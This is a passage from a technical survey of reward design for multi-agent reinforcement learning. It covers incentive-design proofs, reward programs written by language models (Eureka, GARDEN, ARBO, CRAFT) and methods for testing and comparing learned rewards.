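Suppose A is choosing a payment for B. If λ is below 1, the best solution to the penalized problem is for A to pay nothing and assume that B cleans anyway. A then appears to gain 2 − λ, more than the 1 point it would keep after paying B. A larger λ rules out this false solution. Shen and colleagues prove that the follower's remaining shortfall shrinks as λ grows, but the bound on the number of iterations rises roughly in proportion to λ. They also offer a second penalty, which compares the follower's actions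 state by state.

For two followers with exactly opposed rewards, the penalty is instead the sum of what each could gain by changing only its own policy. This sum is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof does not cover the cleaning game, whose players' interests are only partly opposed.

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, allow any number of followers, each of which may have several best policies. The leader's algorithm requires the followers' combined return to equal the best they could achieve, and it resolves ties in the leader's favour. After K iterations with step size ξ, the smallest error so far is at most of order

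√ξ + √(1/(ξK))

The error here combines the followers' shortfall with the solution's distance from a stationary point, where small changes no longer help the leader. More iterations reduce only that distance, so the steps must also shrink for the error to approach zero.

The proof assumes that rewards and payments are bounded, that the cost of paying changes smoothly and that the constraint is differentiable at every iteration. The last assumption can fail when a follower is exactly indifferent, as it often is at the cheapest effective payment. The proof also makes a more restrictive assumption, that no follower affects another's rewards or surroundings. This excludes Cleanup, where one agent's cleaning produces the apples that others eat.

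| Proof | Followers | How it handles several best responses |
|---|---|---|
| Thoma and colleagues | Any number, with no effect on one another | Regularisation leaves only one |
| Shen and colleagues | One, or two with opposed rewards | Regularisation leaves only one |
| Wei and colleagues | Any number, with no effect on one another | Ties go the leader's way |

These results guarantee at most a stationary point, which may be a poor one. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the leader earns 5 if one follower changes its behaviour and 6 if both do. The first follower needs a payment of 1 and the second needs 2. Paying only the first leaves the leader with 4, while paying only the second or both leaves 3. Paying nobody leaves 0, but it is also a stationary point because a small payment would reduce the leader's reward without changing either follower's behaviour.

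Wei and colleagues' experiment with two robots on a grid had the same problem. They compared three runs that all began with payments of 2 to each robot but had different starting policies, and the leader's final scores were 0.07, 1.75 and 8.94. The best run started from policies chosen to suit the leader. The leader also bore only a tenth of the payments' full cost, because the weight on payments was 0.1.

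### Knowing how others learn

LIO and MetaGrad differentiate through the recipients' learning steps, so in their basic form they need access to other agents' policies and gradients. A competitor is unlikely to provide these. The agent giving rewards can instead fit a model of each recipient's policy to the recipient's observed actions. A version of LIO that did this solved the two-agent and three-agent Escape Rooms, though more slowly than the basic version. It still required access to each recipient's observations and rewards, and knowledge that the recipient learned by policy gradients.

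Thoma and colleagues' leader doesn't need to know the followers' learning algorithm, because it observes followers that have already learned to respond almost optimally. But it still needs to know the followers' rewards, as Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*.

Kusaka and colleagues' method infers followers' rewards from their behaviour. Adding a potential to a follower's reward does not change its behaviour, so the leader cannot detect the potential by observing the follower. The potential does change the follower's value estimates, which the leader uses to calculate its gradient, so missing it can introduce an error. Each change in the leader's policy also changes the follower's environment, and Kusaka and colleagues prove that combining estimates from sufficiently varied environments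 cancels this error if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one given the true reward. The method still requires the follower to respond optimally, apart from the regularisation, so it does not model a follower that is still learning.

### Manipulation and bribery

A LIO agent learns to reward other agents in ways that increase its own return, and it can do this with or without cooperating. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself.

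An agent that receives payments can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In an Escape Room where only one agent could leave, a LIO agent trained its partner to pull the lever. The partner could have earned 0 by staying still, but its average reward was below 0 even after payments. Once pulling the lever had become a habit, the LIO agent no longer had to offset the full penalty for pulling it, and the partner explored too little to learn that staying still was better.

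Recipients in LIO cannot refuse a payment. Yang and colleagues suggest that future agents might accept incentives selectively, but they leave open how to prevent misuse. Being able to refuse might protect the recipient, but not other agents. Suppose that when B dumps waste near a third agent, C, A gains 2 points, B loses 1 and C loses 5. If A pays B 1.5 points to do it, A and B each end up half a point better off, so B has reason to accept, although the three together lose 4 points. A's learning signal is the same as when it pays B to clean, because B again loses 1 point and A again gains 2 before the payment.

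A planner that maximises the total payoff would have no reason to offer this bribe, but it might not be able to stop A from offering it. The convergence proofs do not cover this case, because their followers respond separately and cannot make deals. C could outbid A by paying B slightly more than 1 point not to dump the waste, and would still avoid most of the loss, but B would then profit from threatening to dump it.

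## Having a language model write the reward

For most of the learned rewards described so far, a person chose the form in advance, such as a network with fixed inputs or a weighted sum of supplied measurements. A large language model can instead write the whole reward as a program that a person can read and that can include conditions and memory. In the kitchen, the program might reward a cook for picking up a dish only while a soup needs one, and split the points for filling a pot between both cooks.

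A typical search works like this:

1. The designer gives the model the environment's source code, without any existing reward, and a description of the task.
2. The model writes several reward programs.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains new agents on each program.
4. The software scores the trained agents on the task metric and keeps the best program.
5. The model reads that program and a report on the training, then writes new versions.

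Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. The task metric is the outer objective. Unlike DERL's proposer, the language model does not learn during the search, so any improvement in later rounds comes from more information in its prompt or from more attempts.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) established this loop on simulated robots. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs per round for five rounds, and the researchers ran five separate searches for each task, for a total of 400 training runs per task. After each round, GPT-4 was given a record of how every term of the best reward had changed during training, because a score alone does not show why a reward worked or failed. *Eureka* reports that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This figure appears to include ties, since the breakdown has 24 tasks on which Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards.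 All the tasks were single-agent, although some involved two robot hands.

### Eight programs for each kitchen

Urgun and Gungor applied the loop to two cooks on four Overcooked layouts. The model wrote four programs for the cooks' added rewards, read the results, and wrote four more.

Before training, the software checked that each program accepted the right inputs and returned the right outputs, always gave the same output for the same input, kept its rewards within set bounds, and still ran if a measurement was missing. If a program crashed, the model could use the error message to attempt a limited number of repairs. These checks catch broken code, but they cannot detect a working program that rewards the wrong behaviour, such as one that lets a cook collect a small, bounded reward over and over.

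The selection rule offers some protection against such loops, because it counts only delivery points. Urgun and Gungor also calculated three diagnostics for the model to read, which had no effect on selection:

- **Payoff imbalance** compares the total added rewards S₁ and S₂ of the two cooks, as |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|). If one cook collects 30 points and the other 10, the imbalance is 0.5.
- **Incentive alignment** is the correlation between the two cooks' added rewards from step to step.
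- **Action coupling** measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's. It is 0 if their actions are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

None of these diagnostics measures good teamwork directly. If two cooks take turns smoothly and each earns 1 point on alternate steps, their incentive alignment is −1. Two cooks who keep blocking each other could have high action coupling. Urgun and Gungor found that coupling rose over the search on all four layouts, alignment rose on three, and imbalance fell on Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass items across a counter that separates them. They did not run a search without the diagnostics, so it is unclear whether the diagnostics helped the model.

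The returns rose on every layout:

| Layout | Deliveries only | Best of first four programs | Best of next four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

One entry for Coordination Ring is probably a misprint. The reported return is 13 with 0.15 deliveries, but every other return equals 20 points times the number of deliveries, which would give 3 here. The gain in Coordination Ring is large either way. The cooks there made 11.30 invalid deliveries per episode when they learned from deliveries alone, and 0.85 with the best program.

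The comparison shows that the model's intermediate rewards were better than none, but not whether they were better than a person's, because the baseline had no hand-set intermediate rewards. Urgun and Gungor also did not test eight programs written without feedback, so the effect of feedback cannot be separated from the effect of four extra attempts.

### One program for a family of scenarios

A reward that suits one kitchen layout may not suit another, so a designer might need to run a new search for each. In GARDEN, published in October 2026, Urgun instead looked for one program that would work across a family of related scenarios. The model developed one program using three kitchen layouts and another using three SMAX battles. Urgun then froze each program and used it to train new agents on two scenarios outside the search. Because these agents started from scratch, the test measured whether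 the reward itself transferred.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Earlier loops gave their model a standard report, but GARDEN let it look through the environment code, recorded play, learning curves and saved policies, and write its own programs to analyse them. It could also test drafts in up to two trial training runs per candidate. Each search produced six candidates over three generations, and the final choice followed a fixed formula, the average over the three development scenarios of

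(score with the candidate − score with the default reward) / max(|score with the default reward|, 1)

The formula measures relative improvement in the kitchens, where scores are well above 1, and the absolute difference in the battles, where scores are win rates. Because it takes an average, a program can rank first even if it lowers scores in some scenarios. A program that raised returns by 60% in one kitchen and lowered them by 10% in the other two would beat one that raised all three by 10%. A designer who needed a dependable reward might prefer to select programs by their worst scenario, which GARDEN uses only to break ties.

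During the search, the language model found that the second pot in a kitchen named Bottleneck had stayed empty through eight recorded episodes. It wrote a reward that accounted for demand and shared some of the credit for production, and the cooks then used both pots. Average deliveries in the recorded episodes rose from nine to twelve.

The other case was a battle of five marines against six. Agents trained on the model's first draft won 22 of 256 test battles, or 8.6%. The model searched records of the fighting for missed chances to fire, then removed the penalties for each unit's own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. Agents trained on the new draft won 238 of 256, or 93.0%. The individual penalties may have taught units to avoid danger while their teammates fought, but the model changed too many terms at once to tell. GARDEN selected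 neither draft as its final program.

The frozen program raised returns over the default reward by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and 52.5% in Counter Circuit, the two unseen kitchens. For the battles, Urgun also ran two simpler searches with the same number of candidates and trial runs. One gave the model a fixed set of diagnostics and all its earlier designs. The other refined the best program from the previous round, as Eureka does. The table gives win rates on the unseen battles.

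| Reward | Ten marines against eleven | Ten mixed units a side | Average | Model calls in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | None |
| Eureka-style search | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 |
| Fixed diagnostics | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 |

Fixed diagnostics accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average win rate by 33.2 percentage points on their own. GARDEN's open-ended investigation added another 5.7 points but used more than eight times as many model calls. The Eureka-style reward did worse than the default in the mixed battle, so a reward program that does well where the model developed it can still lower performance elsewhere.

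Urgun ran only one search per method. The ten training runs in each unseen scenario measure how much results vary between teams that learn from the same program, but not how much the program would vary between searches. The 5.7-point advantage could therefore partly reflect a lucky search. The methods also differed in several ways at once, including the model's level of effort.

"Unseen" also needs qualification. Urgun had already examined one of the two battles in pilot runs, and ten marines against eleven is a larger version of a battle in the development set. Both kitchens are well-known layouts that may have been in the language model's training data. The default reward in the kitchens may also have been weaker than usual, because Urgun did not fade out its intermediate rewards as JaxMARL's reference setup does. The gain might be smaller when compared with the faded version.

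### Letting the model use the whole history

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) argue that fixed search rules waste expensive training runs. Eureka carries forward only the best program from each round. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges earlier programs in a tree and chooses which branch to extend, but it also shows the model only a few at a time. In searches of this kind on seven robot-hand tasks, Li and colleagues found that 77% of 684 programs neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt.

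The ARBO system keeps every program with its score, training curves and error messages. The model searches these files, records possible causes of failure, and chooses what to write next. It cannot alter the recorded results or run the evaluation. A simple outside rule determines when it refines the best program and when it starts afresh, because it may otherwise keep refining one idea.

Li and colleagues tested ARBO on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, using 128 programs and the same language model for each method. ARBO's average success rate was 91.8%, which is 29.9% higher than the average of five rival methods but only about 16% higher than Eureka, the strongest of them at 79.2%. RF-Agent averaged 70.7%, although Gao and colleagues had reported that it outperformed earlier methods. The ranking evidently depends on the test, the language model and perhaps who runs the comparison.

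ARBO's model processed about 177,000 tokens, or fragments of text, for each program, about 45 times as many as Eureka's. The extra processing may still be worthwhile, because training agents on one program took about an hour on average. But a weak language model cannot use the extra access. ARBO achieved almost no improvement with a model that did not reason before answering.

Only one of ARBO's four test domains had several learners. In simulated road networks, each set of traffic lights learned separately from its own reward, so any incentive to coordinate had to come from the program. All the methods performed almost equally well, and ARBO's gain was slightly below the average of the others. The lights received information about delays at every step, which probably left less for the search to improve. ARBO's large gains are therefore good evidence about designing rewards for difficult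 single-agent tasks, but not about coordinating agents.

### Limiting the model to a potential

A designer can reduce the risk of faulty code by having the model set numbers instead of writing code. In *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026), the model sets only the strength of a potential-based shaping reward and the weights of the six measurements that make up the potential. Wu and colleagues tested the method on a foraging game in which agents search a grid for food and coordinate to collect it, so the measurements include how much of the grid the agents have explored, how well they have divided up the food and whether they are ready to collect it together. Because the potential also depends on a memory of earlier events, such as failed attempts to collect food, they do not claim the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

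One copy of the language model diagnoses problems in training and another proposes new reward weights. The software then copies the partly trained agents and briefly trains each copy under a different proposal, while a control copy continues with the old weights. It adopts a proposal only if the copy trained under it clearly does better than the control. In one run, the best proposal at the first checkpoint scored 0.383 and the control scored 0.216, so the software adopted the proposal. At the second checkpoint, the best proposal scored 0.767 and the control scored 0.765, so the software kept the old weights.

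LLM-ALSO helped most in harder games. On a 15 × 15 grid with three agents and four pieces of food, teams trained with MAPPO and LLM-ALSO averaged a return of 0.72 over training. MAPPO teams averaged 0.58 with weights the model chose once, 0.55 with fixed hand-set weights, and 0.42 with no added reward. With QMIX on the same grid, every method failed, and the best team reached only 0.10. On easier grids, all the methods eventually reached the maximum return, but LLM-ALSO often reached it sooner.

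Testing proposals this way takes a lot of extra training. The initial search and short trials used up to 11 million steps, in addition to about 2 million for the final run. Choosing the best of several copies can improve results even if the new weights do nothing, because some copies improve more than others by luck. Wu and colleagues reduce this effect by requiring a clear margin over the control. They could have measured it by training several copies with unchanged weights and keeping the best.

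### Robots and trucks

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to break a robot task into stages and write a reward for each one. For two robot arms lifting a pot, the stages might be to approach the handles, grip them and lift together. The robots start each new stage with the policy they learned in the previous one. A vision-language model then judges from pictures and measurements whether they have succeeded. If they have not, it uses the training curves to suggest changes.

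In one attempt, the arms kept the pot level but did not lift it far enough. The reward for lifting was 80 times the square of the pot's height. If height is in metres, raising the pot by the required 5 cm earned only 0.2 points. The model changed the reward to 200 times the height, so the same lift earned 10 points, and halved the reward for balance. The arms then lifted the pot.

Choi and colleagues tested CRAFT on this task and two others, in which a pair of four-legged robots had to pass through a narrow gate or use a seesaw to reach a platform. The table gives average success rates for the best three of five attempts with each method.

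| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward supplied with the environment | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% |
| CRAFT's final reward, without stages | 15.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Eureka, limited to nine training runs | 83.3% | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| CRAFT | 78.3% | 59.3% | 94.7% |

The second row suggests that much of CRAFT's success came from the stages, because the same final reward did far worse without them. Leaving out the two worst attempts makes every method look more reliable than it was. Of CRAFT's five attempts at each task, one failed completely at the gate, two at the seesaw and one with the pot. Eureka did slightly better than CRAFT at the gate, although it had only nine training runs, far fewer than usual.

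The vision-language model classified 30 of 35 final attempts correctly and labeled the other five, all successes, as failures. This is the safer error here because it only leads to more training. When Choi and colleagues transferred the gate policy to two real robots, it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs.

*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025), published in a journal in 2026, simulates a larger team of agents, with 100 trucks on roads between 41 cities in China's Yangtze River Delta. Trucks save fuel by driving close together in platoons, but waiting for one another can make them late. GPT-4o had tended to refer to variables that did not exist, so it first answered questions about the simulation's code, such as when trucks count as a platoon. It then wrote rewards and revised them in later rounds by adding or removing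 a term, changing the weights or trying a new idea. The software considered only rewards whose training results had risen and settled, so that none would be chosen for a brief peak.

The table shows how the best result compared with that of a reward written by human experts, calculated from the reported scores.

| What the trucks could adjust | Goal: profit from platoons | Goal: platooning minus delay |
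|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | +13.0% | +17.4% |
| Speed | −3.3% | +14.6% |
| Both | +7.1% | +21.0% |

The model's reward therefore did worse in one of the six scenarios, although the paper's abstract describes it as consistently better. Rewards from a Eureka search did worse than the human ones in all three scenarios where profit was the only goal, and better in the three that also counted delay. Rewards may be harder to write by hand when goals compete, which would leave the model more room to improve on them.

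### The claim that reward engineering is ending

In *The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026), Su, Sun and Yu argue that designing rewards by hand for multi-agent systems is becoming obsolete. They claim that people will increasingly describe what they want in ordinary language, and that language models will turn the description into rewards. The evidence supports some of their premises much better than others.

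Having a language model write the reward doesn't remove the difficulties of hand design, because the agents still learn from numbers. Credit is hard to assign, each agent's environment shifts as the others learn, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. In the three-action game, a program that rewards exactly "earn as much as you can together" will leave the agents with 4 points instead of 10. To avoid this, the model would have to add something like the bonus for the first action, which is still reward engineering. Su and colleagues acknowledge that assigning credit remains hard even when objectives are stated in words.

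The claim that language models can match human designers has the strongest support. Su and colleagues based it on Eureka and similar single-agent work, and said that direct multi-agent demonstrations were limited. In the truck study, a language model had already beaten human experts in five of six scenarios. GARDEN has since beaten the default rewards in all four unseen scenarios, but default rewards are a weaker standard than rewards a specialist has tuned for the scenario. Eureka-style methods failed in one battle scenario and three truck scenarios, which shows that the result also depends on how the language model searches.

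Su and colleagues also hold that language expresses goals better than numbers do, because "collaborate efficiently" carries meaning that a weighted sum loses. They recognise that vague instructions are a problem and that different models may interpret the same one differently. An instruction can also leave out trade-offs that a weighted sum has to specify. The truck model was told to form as many platoons as possible while reducing delay, which didn't specify how much delay was acceptable in exchange for more platooning. Under the numerical objective, driving 60% of the distance in platoons with a 10% delay scores the same as driving 50% with no delay. In every search described here that selected rewards by results, a person had supplied the numerical score. CRAFT came closest to working from words alone, because a vision-language model judged each stage against a written description, but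 Choi and colleagues still defined success at the full task by measurements such as the pot's height and tilt.

Another premise is that a language model can keep adjusting the reward as the agents change. LLM-ALSO provides the best evidence for this, but also a reason for caution, since in one run the best choice at the second checkpoint was to leave the reward unchanged. Su and colleagues themselves warn that frequent changes may destabilise learning. GARDEN's programs stayed fixed throughout training and still worked in new scenarios, so a good reward may need less adjustment than this premise suggests.

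Their weakest argument is that objectives stated in language are aligned with human intentions by default. A manager can read and approve "minimise delivery time while avoiding collisions", but the agents learn from the program the language model writes, which may not match that sentence. Even a program that scores well may produce unwelcome behaviour. In CRAFT's pot task, Eureka's best policy lifted the pot with the arms in unnatural positions that would be hard to reproduce on real robots. Su and colleagues also draw an analogy with training language models on answers that software can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems, though they concede that this is a different kind of training. The analogy may even count against them, because the reward in those cases comes from a precise check rather than a description in ordinary language.

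Su and colleagues expect the method to save more human effort as teams grow, because one sentence can describe the goal for 2 agents or 50. The study of 100 trucks gives this some support. However, nobody in these studies measured how much human time the method saved, and people still had to build the simulation, define the score and choose the scenarios. Su and colleagues proposed five experiments to test their claims but had not run any of them when they published. One would examine team size, and in another, 60 people would try to predict and correct agents' behaviour from either a sentence or reward code.

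They also list conflicts between individual and collective interests among the problems that hand-written rewards have failed to solve. None of the studies described here tested a model on such a conflict, because the cooks, soldiers, foragers, robots and trucks all shared a goal. If a designer asked for a reward that would make the agents in Cleanup cooperate, a model could reasonably write a team reward, a penalty for unequal payoffs or a system of payments. These can divide the work and the apples very differently, and the word "cooperate" does not specify which division the designer wants.

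## Testing a reward and comparing hand-set with learned ones

Studies of learned rewards choose their own baselines, scenarios and numbers of training runs, so their results are hard to compare. In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma proposes tests for rewards that change during training and states what a reader cannot conclude if a study omits one. The table adapts these tests to the choice between a hand-set and a learned reward. The last two rows are additions to Bahrpeyma's reporting criteria and matter whenever an algorithm or a language model has searched for the reward.

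| Test | Conclusion blocked without it |
|---|---|
| Score every run by the task metric, throughout training | A rising training reward means better behaviour |
| Train teams with no added reward | The added reward caused the gain |
| Train teams with the best hand-set reward | Learning the reward was worth the trouble |
| Freeze the learned reward | Changing the reward during training helped |
| Give both sides the same tuning budget | The better method won, and not the longer search |
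| Feed in a deliberately wrong signal | The method tolerates bad advice |
| Train with several random seeds | The difference is larger than chance |
| Repeat the whole reward search | The method finds good rewards reliably |
| Try new layouts, team sizes and partners | The reward works outside the scenarios used to find it |

### Scores and baselines

Training totals under different rewards are on different scales, so comparing them favors whichever reward gives more points. For example, two cooks who make nine deliveries earn 180 points if only deliveries count, and 333 if the reward also gives 17 points along the way for each soup.

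Comparing against training without added rewards shows whether they help at all. To choose between methods, the designer also needs to compare against the best hand-set reward a person could find for the same scenarios, not just a library's default weights.

Freezing a learned reward shows how much of its gain comes from the formula itself and how much from changing the formula during training. In Cheng and colleagues' household tasks, a single formula used throughout training achieved about three quarters of the gain, and changing it between stages added the rest.

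To test how a method handles a wrong signal, a designer could reward cooks in a simulated kitchen for fetching dishes that no soup needs, then count the deliveries the team loses before the method learns to ignore this reward. Bahrpeyma also asks whether a task's rewards are sparse by nature or only because researchers withheld some of them, as Abboud and Gal did. A task with withheld rewards may still have a smooth structure that a learned reward can exploit, so the gain may not carry over to naturally sparse tasks.

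### Seeds, searches and partners

Suppose the number of deliveries varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2. With three runs for each of two rewards, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6, so a true gain of two deliveries could easily go unnoticed. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 0.9.

A search adds variation of its own, because it might have produced a different reward. If m independent searches each produce a winner, and the designer trains n new teams on each winner, the average score has variance

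σ²(search)/m + σ²(run)/(m × n)

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 between searches and 2 between runs of the same reward, the mean score from one search with ten runs of its winning reward has a standard error of 2.1. Five searches with two runs each also use ten final runs, but reduce the standard error to 1.1.

The winning reward's score in the search is also too high on average. If six candidates were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 2, the highest score would be about 2.5 above the true level on average. Training new teams with the winning reward and using their scores instead removes this bias.

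*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for testing in new scenarios. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, and nobody notices the error until a change in the environment makes A unreachable and the agent goes to C. A designer can test the trained cooks' policies by placing them in a new kitchen, or test the reward by using it to train new cooks there. Urgun did the latter with GARDEN.

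Testing with a different team size can expose other faults. For example, when one soup is ready, five cooks might each earn 3 points for fetching a dish, unless the reward accounts for dishes the cooks already hold.

To test whether cooks can work with new partners, the designer can train four pairs on the same reward, then match the first cook of each pair with the second cook of every other pair, which gives 12 new pairs. If the original pairs make nine deliveries and the new ones make two, each original pair has probably learned its own convention, such as always walking clockwise. The reward may still be good enough for teams that stay together.

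### Counting the training runs

Suppose a search, much like GARDEN's, proposes six reward programs and trains one team on each in three scenarios. This takes 18 runs. If the language model can also test drafts in two trial runs per candidate, each in one scenario, the search takes up to 12 more, for a total of 30. A person tuning the kitchen's three intermediate weights could use the same runs in several ways:

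| Plan for tuning by hand | 18 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run per setting in each of three scenarios | 6 settings | 10 settings |
| Three runs per setting in each of three scenarios | 2 settings | 3 settings, with 3 runs left |
| All 27 combinations of three values per weight, in one scenario | 18 combinations | All 27, with 3 runs left |

A study that compares a 30-run search with untouched default weights therefore leaves out up to ten attempts at tuning the hand-set reward. The default weights already reflect some earlier tuning, but a language model's training data may also include many published rewards.

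Counting runs is fair only if they are equally long, so if trial runs are shorter, the designer should count simulated steps instead. A meta-gradient method may need only one long run to learn its reward, but the runs used to choose its learning rate and update frequency also count. The designer should total model calls and human working time separately, because the number of runs includes neither.

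A full comparison takes a lot of compute. It needs 360 training runs, slightly fewer than Eureka's searches used on a single task. Five searches of 30 runs each take 150, and five people tuning by hand with 30 runs each take another 150. Training two teams on each of the ten resulting rewards in each of two new scenarios adds 40, and training ten teams without shaping in each scenario adds 20.

### Comparing rewards without training

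A designer could avoid some of these runs by measuring how different two reward functions are before training. Subtracting one from the other does not work, because a large difference can leave the ranking of policies unchanged, as when every reward is doubled. Reversing the sign of a very small reward also reverses the ranking, even though the numbers barely change.

The EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward R:

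C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If a potential has added −Φ(s) to the reward for leaving s, it has added the same amount to R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts. The two cancel, and so do the terms for s′. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a sample of transitions:

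distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the cleaned rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exactly opposed. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward, even in an environment with different rules. But the limit is loose because it includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ is 0.99.

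*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. EPIC can give a nonzero distance to such rewards. For example, if an attempt to pick up a dish succeeds half the time, giving 3 points for every attempt has the same expected value as giving 6 for every success. STARC therefore averages over possible next states as well as removing potentials, then rescales each reward and measures the distance between the results. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that some pair of policies would produce a large loss.

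Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, against 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task, STARC ranked four rewards in the expected order by their distance from the true one. But it estimated a distance of about 0.9 for a reward that differed only by a potential, when the correct distance was 0. Noise in the estimate probably caused the error, so a designer working with sampled data should trust the ranking more than the distances themselves.

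EPIC also has a sampling problem, because its averages include moves between states that no agent could make, and a learned reward may give meaningless values for these. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced a distance, DARD, whose averages follow the environment's rules. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, stays more accurate when the sample is small. They used it to identify which StarCraft team had produced a set of game scores, with 76.5% accuracy against 67.4% for EPIC. Each team had only one score, so this does not test separate rewards for separate agents.

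### Accurate rewards that train poor policies

Fluri and colleagues found that a learned reward with low error can yield a poor policy. The error is averaged over some collection of behaviour, and training leads agents away from that behaviour. Suppose a learned kitchen reward is correct except that it gives 5 points for putting a soup back in the pot, which happens in one of every 1,000 recorded steps. Its average error is only 0.005 points per step. But a cook that alternates between taking the soup out and putting it back for a 400-step episode would put it back 200 times and collect 1,000 points from that error.

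Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind for a simple maze. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random movement and almost zero on data from an expert. New agents trained on it had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Data that mixed expert and random movement gave a distance of 0.397, which would have exposed the problem.

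Two other rewards in the same maze were learned with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside these rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored only −27.3 and −30.7. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of failure in rewards learned from preferences and found that its severity depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of recorded behaviour. They call for more tests that retrain agents from scratch.

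LIIR and similar multi-agent methods also learn a reward alongside one team, so the designer should test the reward by freezing it after training and then training a new team on it. If the new team fails, the original team may still be usable, but the designer has no evidence that the reward will work for another team.

### Why distances do not settle the matter for teams

Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work. If all agents share one reward, a designer could treat their joint action as a single action and compare how two rewards rank joint policies. If each agent has its own reward, the designer could compare rewards one agent at a time, holding the other agents' policies fixed. The designer can still safely remove a potential here if it depends only on the state and not on the other agents' actions. Garrido-Merchán calls this condition essential.

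Two rewards a small distance apart can still lead to different outcomes. Suppose both agents in the cleaning game receive a bonus for cleaning, set at either 0.9 or 1.1. Over the four possible outcomes, an agent's rewards under the two bonuses have a correlation of 0.995 and a distance of only 0.05. With the 0.9 bonus, cleaning lowers an agent's reward by 0.1, so neither agent cleans in equilibrium. With the 1.1 bonus, cleaning raises it by 0.1, so both clean, and their total payoff before bonuses rises from 0, the lowest of the four outcomes, to 2, the highest.

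Equilibria of the same game can also have different values. For this reason, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single-agent measure of lost return with the Nash gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy:

gap = max over i and πᵢ′ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]

Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected return under the true reward. In the original cleaning game, the gap is 1 when both agents clean and 0 when neither does. The gap measures whether behaviour is stable, so the designer still needs the task metric to judge whether that behaviour is good.

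Freihaut and Ramponi also show that observing only one equilibrium reveals little about the players' rewards. If two players in a Stag Hunt always hunt together, one reward that explains their behaviour makes hunting the best choice even when the partner forages. Under that reward, both players foraging is no longer an equilibrium, as it is in the real game. New players trained on the inferred reward would hunt together more readily than players of the real game.

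### What an audit of published experiments found

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Most used few training runs, and there was no clear standard for how many to use. About 40% of the 2021 papers did not remove any part of a new method to see which parts mattered.

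Baselines were also unreliable. Published win rates for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed even between papers that used the same game version, training length and, as far as the papers reported, settings. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on which paper's QMIX results it is compared with.

The choice of scenarios could also reverse a result. In the original data for 14 StarCraft maps, QMIX did better than VDN and learned faster. Gorsane and colleagues picked six of these maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, a typical selection in the literature. On those six, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. By 2021, the best published win rates on most of the popular maps were close to 100%, possibly because researchers had fitted their methods to the maps.

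"Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL" recommends ten independent training runs, the same computing budget for tuning every method, and a fixed set of scenarios chosen by the benchmark's designers. The final score comes from retesting the best joint policy found during training over 320 episodes. Reward designers should also look at the whole training curve, because the best policy's score can leave out a later decline like the one in inequity-averse groups playing Harvest.

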